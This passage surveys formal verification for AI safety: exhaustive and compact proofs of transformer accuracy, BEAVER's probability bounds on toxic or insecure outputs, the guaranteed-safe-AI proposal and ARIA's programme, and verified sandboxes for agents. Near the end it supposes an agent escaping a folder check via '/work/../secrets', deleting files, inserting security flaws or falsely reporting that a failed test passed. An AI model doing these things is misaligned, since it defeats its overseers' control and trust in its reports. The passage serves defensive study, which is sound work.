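These proofs cover small changes to one input at a time. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead proved how accurate a model is over all its inputs. They trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention layer, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all, and the record of that computation is a proof of the model's exact accuracy. With ten numbers, there would be more than 10^18 inputs.

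A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the model works. Gross and colleagues found from the weights that the models attend about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the one just below it, and then copy the number they attend to most. They used this to build proofs in two parts. First, they proved by hand, once for all models of this type, that the result of a certain calculation on the weights never exceeds the model's true accuracy. A computer then runs the calculation on a particular model.

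One of these theorems reduces the problem to inputs with at most three different numbers. For example, the model is certain to be correct on the input 10, 20, 50, 30 if it is correct on every input that ends in 30, has 50 as its largest number and contains at most one other number, either 10 or 20. Two such inputs are 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
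|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third needs 16 times fewer operations than the second, but its guarantee is another 25 points lower. The guarantee drops because the calculation assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation makes the guarantee weaker but not false. The explanation plays much the same role as a loop invariant.

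The main difficulty is that small errors multiply. The attention scores depend on a product of several matrices, which a very simple approximation captures accurately. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the accuracy guarantee became worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small in practice. If so, deeper models will be much harder to verify.

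Later work has produced better explanations and a way to automate the proofs. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks trained on a problem from abstract algebra and found that a more complete explanation gave tighter bounds from shorter proofs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a second network that breaks down the activity in many layers of a model into simpler features. No one would then have to write a new proof for each model. Its experiments used small language models, mainly one with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The method gave meaningful bounds within single layers, but not for a whole model.

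### Generated text as a bounded check

A language model produces text one token at a time. Each run of the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until it picks an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. Checking every response to a prompt up to a given length is therefore a bounded check, with one run of the network for each token.

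With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 possible responses of one token, 2.5 billion of two, 125 trillion of three, and roughly 10^150 of 32, which is about two dozen English words. This count does not depend on the number of weights.

Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so with plain random sampling almost any text is possible, including harmful text, and it makes more sense to ask how likely a harmful response is. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) explore part of the tree of responses and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. This total never exceeds the true probability of harm, whichever branches they explore, so they can steer the search towards harmful text using patterns in the model's internal activity, even if those patterns are unreliable. Because the total is only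 a lower bound, the method can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates lower and upper limits on the probability that a model's response is acceptable. Suppose the tool has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.7 and unacceptable ones with 0.2. The remaining 0.1 is undecided, so the probability of an acceptable response is between 0.7 and 0.8. BEAVER always extends the most likely unfinished response, and Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order needs fewer runs of the model to settle every response above a chosen probability.

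They tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion weights. Each task had 300 prompts, many of which combined a request with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. They called a prompt safe if the probability of an acceptable response was at least 90%, and risky if it was lower. The table gives the results for three of the models:

| Model | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
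|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt. It can handle large language models because it only runs them on particular pieces of text, whereas the proofs about embeddings have to follow a whole region of inputs through every layer. Each BEAVER result therefore covers only a single prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues can estimate the share of risky prompts in a larger collection, but only statistically.

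Responses in these two tasks could have at most 32 tokens, and BEAVER treats a response that reaches the limit as complete. The limit therefore works like an unwinding assumption, and BEAVER would accept a response that first turned toxic at the 33rd token. Wadhwa and colleagues expect the number of branches to explode for longer responses.

A proof for responses of any length would need an invariant, a statement about the text so far that stays true whichever token comes next. With plain sampling, hardly any useful statement meets that condition. A program can enforce an invariant by blocking tokens that would break a rule, such as the syntax of a data format, but then the proof is about that program and would hold for any model.

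Unlimited length also makes verification undecidable, which it is not for networks that run a fixed number of times. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers that can write unlimited intermediate steps can carry out any computation. A length limit helps in theory. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that, for a class of two-layer transformers with inputs of limited length, deciding whether a model avoids a given output on every input is co-NP-complete. This is as hard as proving a Boolean formula unsatisfiable, which SAT solvers can often do in practice.

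### What counts as harmful

Every BEAVER result depends on a program, called an oracle, that decides whether a response is acceptable. For toxicity, the oracle is another neural network, and a response fails if its score reaches 0.5. For insecure code, it is a set of rules that look for suspicious patterns. For privacy, it is a list of 3,294 email addresses. Only the list defines its property exactly, and that property is much narrower than protecting privacy. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification and that their guarantees are relative to the oracle.

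Honesty is harder to specify because it depends on what the model believes as well as what it writes. If a model writes "I saved the file" when it has not, it may be lying or mistaken, and an oracle given only the text cannot distinguish the two. A specification would need to define the model's beliefs in terms of its internal activity, and nobody has such a definition.

A formal definition can also be too strict. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, a trusted system as one that people assume to be safe, and general intelligence as always matching or exceeding human ability. It proves that no system can have all three properties. But few people would demand that a useful assistant never make a false claim, so the theorem has little bearing on weaker standards of safety.

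### The guaranteed-safe-AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave and respond to its actions. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof about a car on the highway fits this pattern, with equations of motion as the world model and the absence of collisions as the specification.

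The main objection concerns the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough for strong guarantees. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* similarly notes that we don't know what many molecules in the human body do.

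Dalrymple and colleagues had partly anticipated this. Their world model can be incomplete and can allow for more outcomes than could really happen. That works for a car, where a few limits on speed and braking cover what the other driver might do. For an assistant that advises millions of people, a model that covered everything they might do with the advice would probably rule out almost nothing. AI has made proofs much easier to produce since 2024, but that does not supply the missing facts about the world.

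The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on the proposal. In ARIA's 2024 announcement, Dalrymple, then the programme's director, hoped for AI systems with the kind of safety assurances people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. By November 2025, the programme had stopped selecting a team to develop specialized AI models because, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general models had improved faster than expected. The leading candidate for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall.

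Nora Ammann, the current director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The plan moves £18 million from machine learning to verification tools and makes cybersecurity the first area of application. The original aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers", but Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely. The plan leaves open how far AI can speed up the work, which depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are.

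This brings the programme closer to its critics. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to build verified software, but not as a substitute for making AI itself safe. Work on world models has also progressed, though it does not answer Dickson's objection. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes agents that plan with a verified program instead of a learned model of their surroundings. Any remaining error is then in the specification or in how the agent perceives the world.

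### Verifying the software around a model

Permission checks and sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach on a computer, are ordinary software, so both methods already apply to them. Suppose an AI agent may only edit files in the folder /work, and a small program checks each file path the model outputs before allowing the edit. A faulty version accepts any path that begins with "/work/". This lets through "/work/../secrets", because ".." means "go up one folder". A bounded check of all paths of up to eight characters would find the error, because "/work/.." is one of them.

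A better version reads the path one name at a time and counts how many folders below /work it has reached. It adds 1 for an ordinary name, subtracts 1 for "..", and refuses the request if the count would drop below zero. The loop invariant is that the path so far leads to a place inside /work, at the depth given by the count. Induction then proves this for paths of every length.

Neither check needs any information about the model. Both treat the request as arbitrary text, just as the seL4 proof lets applications do anything with the memory they can reach, so the result holds for a model of any size, even one trying to get out. The result still depends on the operating system reading paths as the checks do. If /work contains a link to another folder, for example, the count no longer reliably shows where the path leads.

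This approach has worked outside AI. According to Ammann, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security testers in HACMS, a US defence research programme whose test systems included a crewed helicopter. For systems that control physical equipment, Ammann proposes combining the main controller with a monitor and a backup controller, and verifying the combination.

None of this proves that the model is honest or harmless. The verified check keeps an agent inside /work, but the agent can still delete the files there, add a security flaw to the code or tell its user that a failed test passed. Narrower permissions would prevent some of this but would make the agent less useful. Blocking all code changes, for example, would also stop it from fixing flaws.
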